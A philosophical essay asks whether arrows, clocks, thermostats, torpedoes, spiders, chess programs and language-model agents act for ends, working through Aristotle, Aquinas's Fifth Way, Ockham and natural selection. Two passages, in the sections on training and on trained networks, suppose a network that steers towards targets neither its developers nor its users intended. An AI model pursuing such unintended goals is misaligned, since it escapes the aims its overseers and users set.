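# Do Designed Systems Act for Ends? The Arrow, the Clock and the Intentional Stance

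## What it means to act for an end

To act for an end is to do something for the sake of a result, as people walk for the sake of their health. Philosophers call the study of ends, and of explanations that appeal to them, teleology, after the Greek *telos*, "end". Few people dispute that humans act for ends, but whether anything without a mind does so has been debated since antiquity. Designed things are a difficult case because a clock, for example, clearly has a purpose, but someone had to decide what that purpose was. Machines that steer themselves, and more recently computer programs that carry out whole projects on a typed request, have made the case more difficult.

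### Seven examples

When an archer draws and releases a bow, the bow passes its stored energy to the arrow in a single push. The feathers or plastic vanes at the tail, called fletching, then spin the arrow and keep it stable in the air, according to *Dynamic Characterization of Arrows through Stochastic Perturbation* (2019). Nothing on the arrow detects where the target is, so if the target moves after the release, the arrow misses.

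A mechanical clock runs on a falling weight or a coiled spring. The clockmaker adds an escapement to keep the weight from dropping all at once. Each swing of a pendulum frees one tooth of a wheel, which lets the hands move by a fixed amount, and the tooth pushes the pendulum to keep it swinging. No part of the clock registers the time of day, so a clock that starts ten minutes slow will not correct itself.

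A thermostat registers the thing it regulates. It measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting on the dial, and switches the heating on or off. A homing torpedo works the same way, with more parts. The American Mark 24 entered service in 1943. After an aircraft dropped it, it circled at a set depth until its four underwater microphones picked up enough noise from a submarine. The noise then controlled the steering, and the torpedo turned towards its source.

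A garden spider builds its web mostly by touch. It uses its front legs to find existing threads and measure the distances between them, according to *Spider webs inspiring soft robotics*. It builds in a regular order: exploration, the hub and first spokes, the frame, the remaining spokes, a temporary spiral, and the sticky spiral that catches prey. Spiders kept to this order even in the zero-gravity experiment of *Spiders in space*. The web's measurements vary much more. The spider sets the spacing anew at every point where it attaches the sticky thread, using cues such as the distance to the hub and the angle of the spoke to gravity. When an experimenter cuts away part of the temporary spiral, the cues conflict, and the spider often follows some and ignores others, according to *Extended spider cognition*.

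A traditional chess program lists the legal moves, follows each through the possible replies several moves deep, scores the resulting positions with a formula its programmers wrote, and plays the move that leads to the best score against the best defence. A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and let it run in a loop. A user can then ask the agent to fix a piece of software, and it will read the files, change them, run the tests and try again if they fail.

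### Five things "it has a purpose" can mean

People say of all seven that they have a purpose, and the remark can make quite different claims:

- The thing shows order: its parts or movements fall into a regular pattern.
- Somebody made it for something.
- It has a function, a job such that failing to do it counts as malfunction.
- It steers towards a state, and adjusts when circumstances push it off course.
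- It wants something.

Only some of these claims are true of a clock. It is orderly, somebody made it to tell the time, and it has a function, since a clock that has stopped is broken. But it does not steer. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines purposeful behaviour by its direction towards a final condition. It grants that the clock's designer had a purpose but denies that the clock's movement has one. The hands reach twelve and go round again, with no final state towards which they are directed. The paper takes a similar view of a gun, which a person can use for a definite purpose or fire at random.

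Rosenblueth and colleagues did, however, count a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as "intrinsically purposeful". Philosophers usually call a purpose extrinsic if a thing has it only because someone makes, directs or uses the thing for it, and intrinsic if the thing has it by its own nature or organisation, whatever anyone wants from it. By "intrinsically", Rosenblueth and colleagues meant that seeking a goal is part of how the torpedo performs. This leaves open whether a goal that engineers built in can be the torpedo's own.

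A device can also steer well without doing what its maker wanted. In the Second World War, Allied escort ships towed noise-makers, including a British device code-named Foxer, to draw off German torpedoes that homed on the sound of propellers. A torpedo drawn to the decoy circled it until its power ran out. It steered faultlessly towards the loudest noise but failed to sink a ship, which was its purpose. Some things steer though nobody made them for a purpose, such as an amoeba moving towards whatever it reacts to. A roulette wheel does have a maker and a purpose, but that purpose is to produce no order at all.

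The claim that a designed system wants something is the easiest to make and, so far, the least supported. A thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees, but few people would say it is disappointed when the temperature falls to nineteen.

### Aristotle's case for ends in nature

The classic attempt to find ends where nobody is deliberating is in Aristotle's *Physics*. Aristotle treats a cause as an answer to the question "why?" and finds four kinds of answer: what a thing consists of, what it is, what set the change going, and what the change is for. For a clock, these would be the brass and steel, the arrangement of wheels that makes it a clock, the clockmaker's craft, and telling the time. Aristotle's own example of the last kind is a man who walks about in order to be healthy. An end that someone cites to explain why a thing happens is a final cause. Aristotle counts only the best stage of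 a process as its end, not just any final one, and he makes fun of a poet who said of a man who had died that he had now got the end for which he was born.

Final causes were uncontroversial in human action and craft, but Aristotle had to argue for them in nature, because Empedocles, a philosopher of the previous century, had offered an account of living things without them. Aristotle sets out the challenge fairly in the eighth chapter of the second book. Rain falls because vapour rises, cools and turns to water. It makes the corn grow, but it does not fall for that purpose, any more than it falls to spoil the grain on a threshing floor. Teeth might likewise come up sharp in front and broad at the back of necessity, and suit biting and grinding only by coincidence. Creatures whose parts happened to fit together survived, and the rest, such as Empedocles' oxen with human faces, died out.

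Aristotle replies that teeth come up in the same way always or nearly always, while results of chance do not. People attribute frequent rain to coincidence in summer, for example, but not in winter. He argues that such things are either coincidences or for an end, and since teeth grow too regularly to be coincidences, they are for an end.

The weak step is the claim that coincidence and ends are the only options. Winter rain is regular too, so by the same reasoning it would have to fall for an end, yet rain was the opponent's example of something that does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* points out that lunar eclipses are also regular, and that Aristotle held in the *Metaphysics* that they have no final cause. The same entry offers a better version of the argument, in which an animal's teeth regularly match its needs and calling that match a coincidence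 leaves it unexplained. This version supports ends as the best available explanation but does not prove that they exist.

An argument of this form is weaker when there are good rival explanations. It was strong against Empedocles, because the death of ill-adapted animals explains their absence but not why the next calf grows the same teeth as its mother. Inheritance explains that resemblance. *Aquinas’ Fifth Way* (Owens, 2020) describes the modern naturalist view that a plant grows its roots downward because its ancestors survived that way and passed on the mechanism. This explains why the roots grow where the plant needs them without supposing that anything aims at that result. Theories of function disagree about whether the roots then have a real function or only appear to have one.

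Aristotle has another argument, which does not depend on ruling out chance. He reasons that if houses grew, they would go through the same stages that builders now follow. Each stage of building is for the sake of the finished house. Earlier stages of growth are related to later ones in the same way, so growth too is for the sake of what it leads to. He points to swallows' nests and spiders' webs, which the animals make without craft, inquiry or deliberation, and then to plants, whose leaves shade the fruit. His remark about mistakes has lasted better than the rest. When a scribe misspells a word or a doctor pours out the wrong dose, it is a mistake only because they were trying to do something. If a deformed calf is likewise a failure, and not just an unusual calf, then its growth, unlike the falling of rain, had an end that it failed to reach.

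An opponent will deny that the stages of growth are related in the same way as the stages of building, because a builder has a plan of the house and a seed has none. Aristotle answers that "art does not deliberate." He adds that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would produce a ship by nature, and that nature is most like a doctor treating himself. Coope (2021), in *Aristotle on Nature, Deliberation, and Purposiveness*, calls the claim about deliberation puzzling, because some craftsmen obviously have to deliberate.

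One way to understand acting for an end starts from Aristotle's account of how a bronze statue is made. Strictly speaking, the statue's moving cause is the art of bronze-casting, the knowledge of which steps lead to a statue, rather than the caster's beliefs and wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Aristotle to be deliberately leaving psychology out of the model he carries over from craft to nature. A caster may stop to think, about a crack in the mould for instance, but the mould comes before the pouring because a statue requires it, whatever the caster is thinking. If that is right, an end can explain a process without anybody having the end in mind. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas kept the ends but put a mind back behind them, comparing natural things to arrows and clocks in *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*.

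### Ends and outcomes

If regularity does not mark out an end, Owens has a good candidate for what does. He argues that a result is an end only if one can identify it as a good before the action starts. A volcano regularly throws up a beautifully patterned cloud of ash, but nobody thinks the eruption was aiming at the pattern. The cloud is a mere outcome, a result that follows from what went before. So is the pattern of hits left by someone who shoots arrows at random at a wall. Owens imagines a man who announces a great shot and, when asked what he is aiming at, replies "I'll tell you afterwards". That man will get an outcome, but he has no goal. A target set in advance also supplies a standard for judging the action. A pianist can play a written piece badly, but it is hard to say what doodling badly at the keyboard would be.

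The thermostat and the chess program do well on this test. The thermostat was set to twenty degrees before the heating came on, and the rules of chess define checkmate before a game starts. The arrow does well only if we count the archer as part of the system. The spider is harder to judge. Its web looks much like others of its species, but the spider has no drawing to consult and places each thread in response to the existing threads and gravity.

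Owens, setting out Aquinas's reasoning, adds that a goal that exists before the action must be held somewhere, and that only a mind can hold it. The obvious reply is that a thermostat dial holds a target temperature without a mind, but this reply is incomplete because a person set the dial.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

A traditional chess program has lines of code that define what counts as a good position, but a language model has no such lines because of how developers make it. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. In pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text through the network. It guesses the next word, and wherever the guess is wrong an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve later guesses. After billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report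 2026* (2026), the result is a base model with a broad stock of information. Post-training refines this model, partly with further chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using good marks for desirable outputs and bad marks for undesirable ones. To make an agent, developers then add scaffolding, which is ordinary code that passes the model a user's request, gives it a memory and tools, carries out the actions it calls for, and feeds back the results so that it can take the next step. Developers write the training procedure and the scaffolding, but they don't write the weights or, line by line, the resulting behaviour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that language models "aren't programmed directly by humans".

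This complicates the question of where the target is. The training objective, the quantity that the procedure adjusts the network to improve, was in place beforehand, but it is the developers' target for the procedure. The user's request is also in place beforehand, but it is the user's target. A programmer cannot look up whether the finished network steers towards either of them, or towards something that merely correlated with high scores during training.

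Sometimes researchers can look inside the network instead. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet and traced the network's activity as it composed the second. Before the second line began, the activity already represented a suitable rhyme, "rabbit", and the line then led up to that word. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and choose the rhyme only at the end. To test whether the early representation affected the line, they altered it. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and one line of verse is not far to look ahead. Still, the model represented a target word before it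 began the line, changing that target changed the line, and no programmer had chosen the word.

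## Aquinas's argument from the arrow to a directing mind

If only a mind can hold a target in advance, a thing without a mind can act for an end only if something with a mind gives it that end. Aquinas uses this idea near the start of the *Summa Theologiae*, in the fifth of his five arguments for God's existence, which philosophers call the Five Ways. The fifth argument is a few lines long, and its only example is an arrow.

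### The Fifth Way in four steps

Weigel (2024), in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas’s Fifth Way*, prints the Latin and divides it into premises. In a slightly shorter form, the argument is:

1. Some natural things that lack cognition act for an end. Their behaviour shows it, because they act always or usually in the same way, and so as to obtain what is best.
2. Whatever lacks cognition tends to an end only if something with knowledge and intelligence directs it, as an archer directs an arrow.
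3. So something with knowledge and intelligence directs these natural things to their ends.
4. So there is an intelligent being that directs all natural things to their ends, and this being we call God.

Step 3 follows from premises 1 and 2. Step 4 is a stronger claim than step 3, since it moves from some things to all things and from some director or other to a single director.

Aquinas gives no example of a natural thing in the passage. In his commentary on Aristotle's *Physics* he uses Aristotle's examples, such as the swallow's nest, the spider's web and the roots of plants, so one could take the Fifth Way to be about living things. Weigel thinks Aquinas more likely meant every natural body, including falling stones and rising hot air. Aquinas defends that view elsewhere, and it fits a conclusion about "all natural things". This reading also makes premise 1 harder to accept, because a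 stone gains nothing obvious by falling, while a plant benefits when its roots reach water.

"Best" here means best for a thing's own end, not best absolutely. Aquinas explains later in the *Summa* that God gave each natural thing its disposition by this standard. People are not the fastest animals and do not have the best sense of smell, as Weigel points out, but their bodies serve well enough to keep them alive for a while.

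### Does regular behaviour show an end?

Aquinas defends premise 1 in *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III. Of Providence*, where he argues that every agent acts for an end. An agent here is anything that brings about an effect, including fire as well as a physician. He reasons that if an agent had no tendency towards any particular effect, nothing would make it produce one rather than another, and so it would produce none. But agents do produce particular effects: fire gives rise to fire, and an olive to an olive. Each agent must therefore tend towards some definite effect, which Aquinas calls its end.

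Aquinas also considers a man who rubs his beard without thinking and so seems to act for no end. He replies that a disorder of the humours, the bodily fluids of medieval medicine, has made the man itch, so the rubbing tends to an end even though his intellect has no part in it.

If a thing's end is just the definite effect it tends to produce, then almost everything has an end, including the volcano with its patterned ash cloud, and Owens's distinction between a goal and a mere outcome disappears. Aquinas needs more than regularity, so he adds the claim that natural things regularly do what is good for them.

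He argues for that claim in *Question Five* of his *Disputed Questions on Truth*, which deals with providence, God's direction of things to their ends. Some early philosophers had explained everything by what things are made of and what acts on them. Aquinas objects that such causes explain why an effect exists but not why it is good. Heat, for example, breaks things down by its nature, but this is useful only up to a certain point and in a certain way, and nothing in the nature of heat keeps it within those limits. If there were no other causes, all usefulness in nature would be due to chance. But chance results are rare, and useful arrangements are the norm in nature, so Aquinas concludes that something must intend them.

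The example of heat is a good one because it shows that anyone offering a rival explanation would have to say what keeps the heating at the useful point. A thermostat does that for a room, though somebody made it and set the dial.

### Ockham's objection

William of Ockham, an English Franciscan who wrote in the century after Aquinas, did not think that reason could find ends in nature. According to Pasnau (2020), in *Teleology in the Later Middle Ages*, Ockham held that fire heats wood rather than cooling it because that is the nature of fire, and that no further explanation is necessary. Ockham thought that someone who strictly followed reason would say that the question "for the sake of what" does not arise about natural actions. As a Christian, he believed that God has a plan for everything, including fire, but he denied that anyone could prove this by looking at fire.

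Ockham did think that people's voluntary actions show that they act for ends. According to Pasnau's essay in *Ancient and Medieval Theories of Intentionality* (2001), he held that an agent gives evidence of an end only if it could act differently, or go wrong, while everything else stayed the same. If a woman could go to the market or stay at home in the same circumstances, she must be going because of something she wants. Fire has no such alternatives. The argument depends on a strong view of free will, on which earlier circumstances don't settle what a free agent will do.

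That test seems too strict. Even if earlier causes determined all human choices, people would still take walks for the sake of their health. A traditional chess program that always plays the same move in the same position would also fail the test, but whether it has an end should not depend on whether its programmers made it choose randomly between equally good moves.

Ockham's simpler point does not depend on the test. The argument from indifference shows that something must settle which effect an agent produces. Ockham can agree and say that the agent's nature settles it, because the argument does not require the effect to be what the agent is for.

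Physics has also moved towards Ockham's view. Aristotelians explained the fall of a heavy body by its natural place, the place where it belongs, so their explanation included an end. Ockham tried to explain the fall by citing only what acts on the body, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Causation* judges that he did not succeed very well. Newton's law of gravitation later described the fall without referring to an end.

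Aquinas anticipated this kind of objection. In *The Five Ways*, the article that contains the argument, he lists among the objections to God's existence the claim that other principles can account for everything in the world, nature being enough for natural things. In *Question Five* he considers the sharper objection that a thing already restricted to one course by its own nature needs nobody to direct it, since direction is meant to prevent a thing from going another way. He answers that a natural thing gets this restriction from whatever gave it its nature, not from itself. In *Of The Government Of Things In General*, a later part of the *Summa*, he compares the necessity in natural things to the motion of an arrow, which is an impression from the archer and not from the arrow.

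Ockham and Aquinas disagree about where explanation stops. Ockham stops at the nature of fire, while Aquinas asks where fire got that nature. His question is fair, but "from a mind" is only one possible answer, and the comparison with the arrow assumes that answer.

### Why the end would need a mind

One reason medieval philosophers connected ends with minds was a puzzle about time. Builders lay foundations for the sake of a house. The house is supposed to explain what they do, but it does not exist yet and may never be built, so it is unclear how it could cause anything.

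The usual answer came from the Persian philosopher Avicenna, who died in 1037. As Pasnau explains it, the house exists first in the builder's mind, where it is a cause, and later on the ground, where it is an effect. Aquinas likewise says that the end comes last in execution but first in the agent's intention. Averroes, who wrote in Muslim Spain in the twelfth century, disagreed about what to call the end. When someone wants to go to the baths, the bath in his mind sets him moving, but he wants to get into the real one, so the real bath is the end. Ockham agreed with Averroes. He argued that people walk for the sake of actual health, not health as it exists in their thoughts, and that one can love a thing that does not exist yet. Both accounts require someone to have the end in mind, and Pasnau suspects that the quarrel is mostly about words.

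With this notion of an end, premise 2 is close to true by definition. If a thing has an end only when a mind has a result in view, and the thing itself has no mind, then the mind must belong to something else. But premise 1 is then hard to support, because to know that a plant's roots have an end in this sense, we would first have to know that some mind has their growth in view, which is what the Fifth Way is supposed to prove.

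On the thin notion, premise 1 is easy to grant, since roots, stones and fire all tend to definite effects, but there is no longer an obvious reason why a definite effect should need a mind. Aquinas writes that the likeness of a natural result exists beforehand in the natural agent, just as the likeness of an intended result exists beforehand in the intellect. An olive stone already has in it whatever makes it grow into an olive tree and not an oak. If the likeness only has to exist beforehand, its presence in the olive stone seems to be enough, without a directing mind.

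The argument works only if "end" has a single meaning that makes both premises true. The best candidate is a result that a thing regularly brings about and that benefits it. Premise 1 is then plausible for living things, and premise 2 depends on the claim in *Question Five* that regular benefits result from either chance or somebody's intention.

### What the arrow leaves out

The comparison with the archer makes premise 2 look stronger in one way. Owens imagines a bystander who sees arrows fly past from behind him and nearly all hit a target painted on a wall. He will rightly conclude that someone is aiming. But he already knows that somebody or something must have sent the arrows, because arrows do not fly by themselves. Roots do grow by themselves, so the comparison also makes the premise look stranger.

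Aquinas was aware of this difference. The archer forces a motion on the arrow that it would not otherwise have had, whereas God gives things their natures, as Aquinas explains in *Of The Government Of Things In General*. Owens illustrates the distinction with Modestine, the donkey that carried Robert Louis Stevenson's bedding through the south of France. Modestine's own concerns were eating and avoiding the goad, and Stevenson used them to get her to carry the bedding, which was his idea. On Aquinas's view, God is responsible for the eating because he made there be such a thing as a donkey, which is a different kind of responsibility from Stevenson's for the carrying. The Thomistic Institute's *How St. Thomas Proves God’s Existence from the Rational Order in Nature* likewise describes an intelligence that arranges the natural motions of things and does not move them directly.

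Aristotle's remark about wood with the art of shipbuilding in it offers a closer comparison. Aristotle seems to have meant that nature needs nobody outside it. In his commentary on the *Physics*, Aquinas instead describes nature as a plan of God's art that God has put into things, as if a shipbuilder could give timber the power to form itself into a ship. If timber did that, most people would look for a shipbuilder, but partly because they know that shipbuilders make ships.

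### One director, with an intellect

Even if something must direct mindless things, it may not have to be very clever. Owens points out that a chimpanzee can use a stick for its own purposes. The chimpanzee supplies the awareness that the stick lacks, and we don't have to credit the chimpanzee with intellect. If *cognitio* means awareness, premise 2 is too strong in requiring the director to have knowledge *and intelligence*.

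Aquinas's reply depends on his view that animals pursue their ends by instinct, without grasping what an end is or how the means are suited to it. He thought only an intellect can grasp this, and so only an intellect can order one thing to another. The chimpanzee could direct the stick, but something else would have to direct the chimpanzee. This answer is consistent, but it makes the premise more demanding, because every animal except human beings now needs a director too. Ockham disagreed here too. According to Pasnau, he held that an animal can act for an end just by desiring it. If he was right, desire and awareness are enough, and the argument does not show that the director must have an intellect.

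Even if everything has a director, it also doesn't follow that one director directs everything. Each arrow in a volley of a hundred has an archer, but there may be a hundred archers. Weigel finds no justification for this step in the Fifth Way itself and collects what Aquinas offers elsewhere. Aquinas argues that things with different and even contrary natures come together in one order, which they would not do unless one governor had ordered them. *Question Five* compares the universe to an army, whose parts are in order among themselves only because the whole army serves its leader.

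This needs two further assumptions, that nature forms a single order and that a single order needs a single source. The army example supports the second only because armies have commanders, but several generals could agree on one plan of campaign. Aquinas may have expected his readers to know these arguments already, and he does not take up God's oneness properly until nine questions later in the *Summa*.

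### Natural selection

*Question Five* rejected Empedocles' view because useful results are too common to be chance. Natural selection explains how they can be common although nobody intends them. Offspring vary, those that suit their surroundings tend to leave more descendants, and the descendants inherit the traits that helped. George (2013) defends the Fifth Way, but in *What Would Thomas Aquinas Say about Intelligent Design?* she explains this point clearly on behalf of Empedocles' modern followers. Lungs may first have appeared by chance, but it was not by chance that they were useful on land or that animals with lungs had young with lungs.

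Natural selection is therefore a third possibility besides chance and intention. It explains, without foresight, the evidence that Aquinas thought strongest, the fitness of a foot for walking or of leaves for shading fruit. It can also account for the limit in his example of heat, because animals whose bodies ran too hot to survive left no young.

George thinks Aquinas could have accepted all this biology. Aquinas already allowed that an event may happen by chance at one level and be a goal at another. His example rests on a false theory of reproduction, in which semen always tends to produce a male and every girl results from some interference. Nature as a whole, in his view, still tends to produce both sexes, and the steady balance between them is not due to chance. George suggests that Aquinas dismissed Empedocles so firmly because he had never seen evidence of new species, apart from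 creatures he believed came from rotting matter.

Her main reply is that critics confuse making a thing with planning it. An architect may never touch a brick, and the bricklayers may not know the plan for the whole building. The mechanism that saves a computer document every few minutes had a designer, even if someone can explain exactly how it works. In the same way, natural causes could fully explain how a new species was produced without settling who, if anyone, planned it. This defends the Fifth Way from the charge that it only fills gaps in science. It also sets Aquinas apart from the American advocates of "intelligent design", who look for organs that natural causes could not have built and whose case weakens each time a biologist finds out how one could have evolved. But while we know that buildings have architects because we can meet them, the fact that a planner is compatible with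 natural causes does not show that there was one.

A stronger Thomist reply is that natural selection cannot fully explain the regularities it needs in order to operate. Chance events happen only among things that already behave in settled ways. In George's example, a man digging a hole for a tree may find treasure, but he cannot cause an eclipse of the moon. Selection likewise requires offspring that mostly resemble their parents, since otherwise a useful change would vanish as soon as it appeared. It also requires stable chemistry and nearly accurate copying, with errors that are sometimes helpful.

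That seems right, but it moves the argument from organs to the basic tendencies of matter, where the evidence for ends is much thinner. A foot is good for the animal that walks on it. It is hard to name anything that a carbon atom gains by forming four bonds. Selection is a possible explanation for plain benefits like the foot's. It doesn't explain why carbon forms four bonds, but we can still answer, as Ockham would, that doing so is carbon's nature.

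George looks for a benefit at the larger scale. About 99 per cent of the species that ever lived are extinct, yet after each mass extinction new species appeared and numbers recovered or nearly did. When trees evolved, new mosses evolved to grow on them. She concludes that nature regularly tends to fill its vacant niches, the ways of living that an environment offers, and that the resulting variety of life is a good. George reports that an ecologist at the University of California, Davis, considers talk of empty niches confused, because a niche belongs to the species that has it, like its colour. She answers that nobody can be a professor unless there is a post to fill. That is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't show that filling niches is an end. Living things multiply and vary, so they will spread into whatever they can live on. The resulting variety looks like an outcome of what each of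 them does, as the ash cloud is an outcome of the eruption, and calling it good does not show that anyone aimed at it.

### The program that found a sentence

In *The Blind Watchmaker*, the biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated selection with a computer program, and George uses the illustration against him. The program had to produce a line from *Hamlet*, 28 letters and spaces long. With 27 characters to choose from, a random string has about one chance in 10<sup>40</sup> of being right. But as George describes the program, it keeps every character that is in the right place and redraws only the others. A program that works this way needs about a hundred rounds on average.

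Dawkins had programmed the computer with which characters to keep. George concludes that the example proves the opposite of what Dawkins wanted, since the order came from an intelligent programmer.

She is right that the program had the whole sentence in advance and that evolution has no such target. The program is therefore a poor model of selection in this respect, but we can't infer anything about nature from that flaw. In nature nothing compares an animal with a stored description. Partial successes are kept because animals that die early leave fewer young. It also doesn't matter that Dawkins wrote the program. Meteorologists write programs that simulate storms, and nobody infers that storms have programmers. The example does show that a search goes much faster when it can keep partial successes, whoever or whatever keeps them.

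### What each side still has to prove

George ultimately treats the directing premise as self-evident. She writes that people may say blind forces could do the programming, but they cannot really think it, and that one can only show them the absurdities that follow. She knows that many educated people do deny the premise, and leaves the reasons for another paper. A defender of the Fifth Way needs more than this. He has to show that the settled tendencies of matter are directed at something and are not merely regular, without already assuming a mind that directs them. He must then show that only an intellect could be responsible, and that there is only one such intellect.

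The critic has less to prove, but he still has to say whether the basic regularities of nature have an explanation and, if they have none, why it is reasonable to stop there. He also has to explain what it means for a heart to fail at its job if nothing in nature is for anything.

Owens traces the disagreement to two views of what it means for a thing to exist. Aristotle and Aquinas thought that a living donkey has a unity that a heap of materials lacks, because it pursues the ends of a donkey. When it dies, it ceases to exist rather than losing a quality, and it leaves a heap. A naturalist sees particles in both cases, which for a time were in an arrangement that kept itself going. Owens judges that each view can accommodate all the evidence, so a proof that starts from one will not persuade people who hold the other. That seems too even-handed about premise 1, because natural selection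 did remove one reason for believing it, namely that nothing else could explain the foot.

### Arrows, thermostats and trained networks

If the Fifth Way is sound, it applies to every made thing that lacks cognition. The arrow's flight to the target comes from the archer. The thermostat's tendency towards twenty degrees comes from whoever built it and set the dial, and the chess program's tendency towards checkmate comes from its programmers. None of them could have an end that did not start in somebody's mind. An agent built on a language model is a harder case, because premise 2 applies only to things without knowledge and intelligence. Using it to trace all of such an agent's ends back to people requires first establishing that the agent has no intellect of its own.

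Training raises a further problem. On George's account, God produces new species by planning for chance, setting up tendencies that will keep the lucky results. Developers do something similar when they train a network, but they do not foresee what they will get. Suppose that a trained network without an intellect steers reliably towards something that neither its developers nor its users had in mind. A believer in premise 2 could say that this is a mere outcome and not an end, however well the network pursued it. Or he could credit it to God's direction of nature as a whole, but the developers would learn nothing about their network from that.

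If the Fifth Way fails, arrows and clocks still have the extrinsic purposes that people give them, whatever one concludes about roots and stones. We know about archers because we have seen them shoot, and we know about clockmakers and torpedo factories from equally ordinary evidence. None of this evidence depends on a principle about everything that lacks cognition. But we would lose the word "only" in premise 2, and with it the assurance that a mindless thing can never come to have an end except through direction by a mind.

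## The clock, and whether an artefact's purpose lies in it or in its maker

An arrow flies for a few seconds, driven by the push the archer has just given it. A clock can go on telling the time for years after its maker has died, so it is a better example for asking where a made thing's purpose is. Aquinas mentions clocks in *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals?*, while answering an objection about a dog.

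### The hound at the crossroads

A hound following a stag comes to a point where three roads lead on. It sniffs at the first and then the second, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing. The story was already ancient when Aquinas gave it to an objector, who takes the hound to have reasoned by elimination: the stag took one of the three roads, but not the first or the second, so it took the third. An animal that can reason like this can presumably also choose. The objector adds that even a sheep eats one grass and refuses another.

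Aquinas denies that either animal chooses, because he thinks choice requires an appetite that could move towards several things. Nature has fixed the sheep's appetite on one particular thing, so when the sheep finds the right grass it moves towards it, just as fire moves up. Nature has fixed the human will too, but only on the good in general, so people can choose which particular good to pursue.

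The hound needs a further answer because it seems to have drawn a conclusion. Aquinas replies that a thing's motion shows the power of whatever moves it, so a thing moved by reason will move in an orderly way even if it has no reason of its own. An arrow flies straight at the target as though it could steer itself, and the same is true of clocks and all other machines that people make. Aquinas adds that natural things stand to divine art as artificial things stand to human art. On this view, the intelligence shown in the hound's move is God's.

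An engineer could easily build a device that supports Aquinas. It would have a scent detector, test the first road, then the second, and drive down the third if it had detected nothing. The device would do what the hound does, but the engineer would have done the reasoning. So the hound's behaviour does not prove that the hound reasons, or that it does not. The proportion cannot settle the matter either, because Aquinas takes the divine craftsman as already established when he states it. A clock's hands go round in the same way whatever happens in the room, while the device and the hound do different things depending on where the scent is.

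### Does acting alike rule out reasoning?

Aquinas says that all animals of one kind act in the same way, and he takes this as evidence that they do not reason. He uses the same test in his commentary on Aristotle's *Physics*, where he says that all swallows make their nests in the same way, but builders make different houses because a builder judges the plan of the house and can change it.

Aquinas argues that swallows do not reason, because if they did, their nests would vary, and the nests are all alike. This argument is weak when a problem has only one good answer. A hundred people who add up the same bill should all get the same total, and a hundred detectives at the hound's crossroads would all take the third road. Animals also vary more than Aquinas supposed. Garden spiders, for example, vary in how they space their sticky thread.

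Even if the test were sound, it would not show that everything that varies its behaviour reasons. A roulette wheel gives varied results without reasoning. A traditional chess program plays different moves in different positions, but two copies with the same settings will usually play the same move in the same position. Aquinas could treat the program like the sheep, whose preferences among grasses are fixed, though the program has a larger set of fixed responses.

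A language model agent is harder to classify. Developers usually have the model pick each piece of text partly at random, so two copies given the same request to fix a program may open different files and write different repairs. On Aquinas's test, this variation removes a reason to deny that the agent reasons, but it doesn't show that the agent does, since a random number generator is enough to make the repairs differ. The difference is more interesting if both repairs work. A better test would be whether a thing changes its means when the old ones stop working, as a builder does when he runs out of stone.

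Aquinas's point about the will does not settle the matter either. The agent is not fixed on any particular task, which makes it look more like a person than a sheep, but the user picks the task.

### The knife and the iron

An "extrinsic purpose" depends on a thing's makers or users, while an "intrinsic purpose" is the thing's own. These terms are modern, but they correspond to a distinction that Aquinas took from Aristotle. In his *Commentary on the Physics*, Aquinas defines a thing's nature as a principle of motion and rest that is in the thing itself and does not belong to it merely by accident.

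Barnes (2012), in *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas*, illustrates this with an iron knife. In medieval physics, a dropped knife falls because iron tends towards the centre of the earth, not because it is a knife. Cutting is its end as a knife, and it has that end because a craftsman gave the iron an edge. The same is true of a clock driven by a falling weight, since the weight tends to go down but no metal tends to tell the time.

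Another way to draw the distinction is to ask who benefits. Kronen and Menssen (2012), in *Hylomorphism and Design*, compare the remark that it is good for a plant to have water with the remark that it is good for a car to have its oil changed. They take the first literally and the second to mean that the oil change is good for the car's owner. They explain the difference by Aquinas's view that an artefact is only an accidental unity, a number of things standing in a certain relation, like pearls on a string, so that strictly speaking there is no car to benefit.

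We can accept the contrast without going that far, since most people who believe that cars exist would still say that the oil change is for the owner. But the contrast needs explaining, because Kronen and Menssen say that water is good for a plant because it helps the plant to complete itself as the kind of thing it is, and a car that runs well is also complete in that sense. The difference seems to be that people decided what a car is for, whereas a plant would need water to grow even if nobody had a use for it.

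A thing with an extrinsic purpose can also have an intrinsic one. Farmers bred wheat to make bread, but water is still good for the wheat itself, even for a stray plant in a ditch that nobody will harvest.

### How a stone differs from an arrow

Aquinas limits his own comparison of natural things to an arrow. In *Summa Theologiae*, he calls the archer's push "violent", in contrast to the natures that God gives creatures. In *Question Twenty-Two* of the *Disputed Questions on Truth*, he distinguishes two ways of directing a thing that does not know its end. An archer merely drives the arrow, which acquires no lasting form that would make the direction its own. But whoever gave a stone its heaviness gave it a form by which it naturally falls. Aquinas concludes that natural things "in a way" go to their ends themselves and are not merely led.

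Aquinas's image of timber that could shape itself into a ship makes the same point. Pasnau reads it as a further answer to Aristotle's remark that art does not deliberate. For Aquinas, the craftsman doesn't deliberate because he has already done so. The art could then be in the wood, but only if a shipbuilder who had already deliberated could put it there.

Kronen and Menssen object that if a plant's nature already orders it to grow, and growing is good for it, a directing mind seems to have nothing left to do. They add that a mind could seemingly no more bring this about than it could make a valid form of inference valid. Barnes answers that the plant acts through a principle of its own, which God gave it. This answer is consistent, and it separates a purpose's origin from its present owner. On Aquinas's view, a root's tendency to grow downwards comes entirely from God and still belongs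 to the root.

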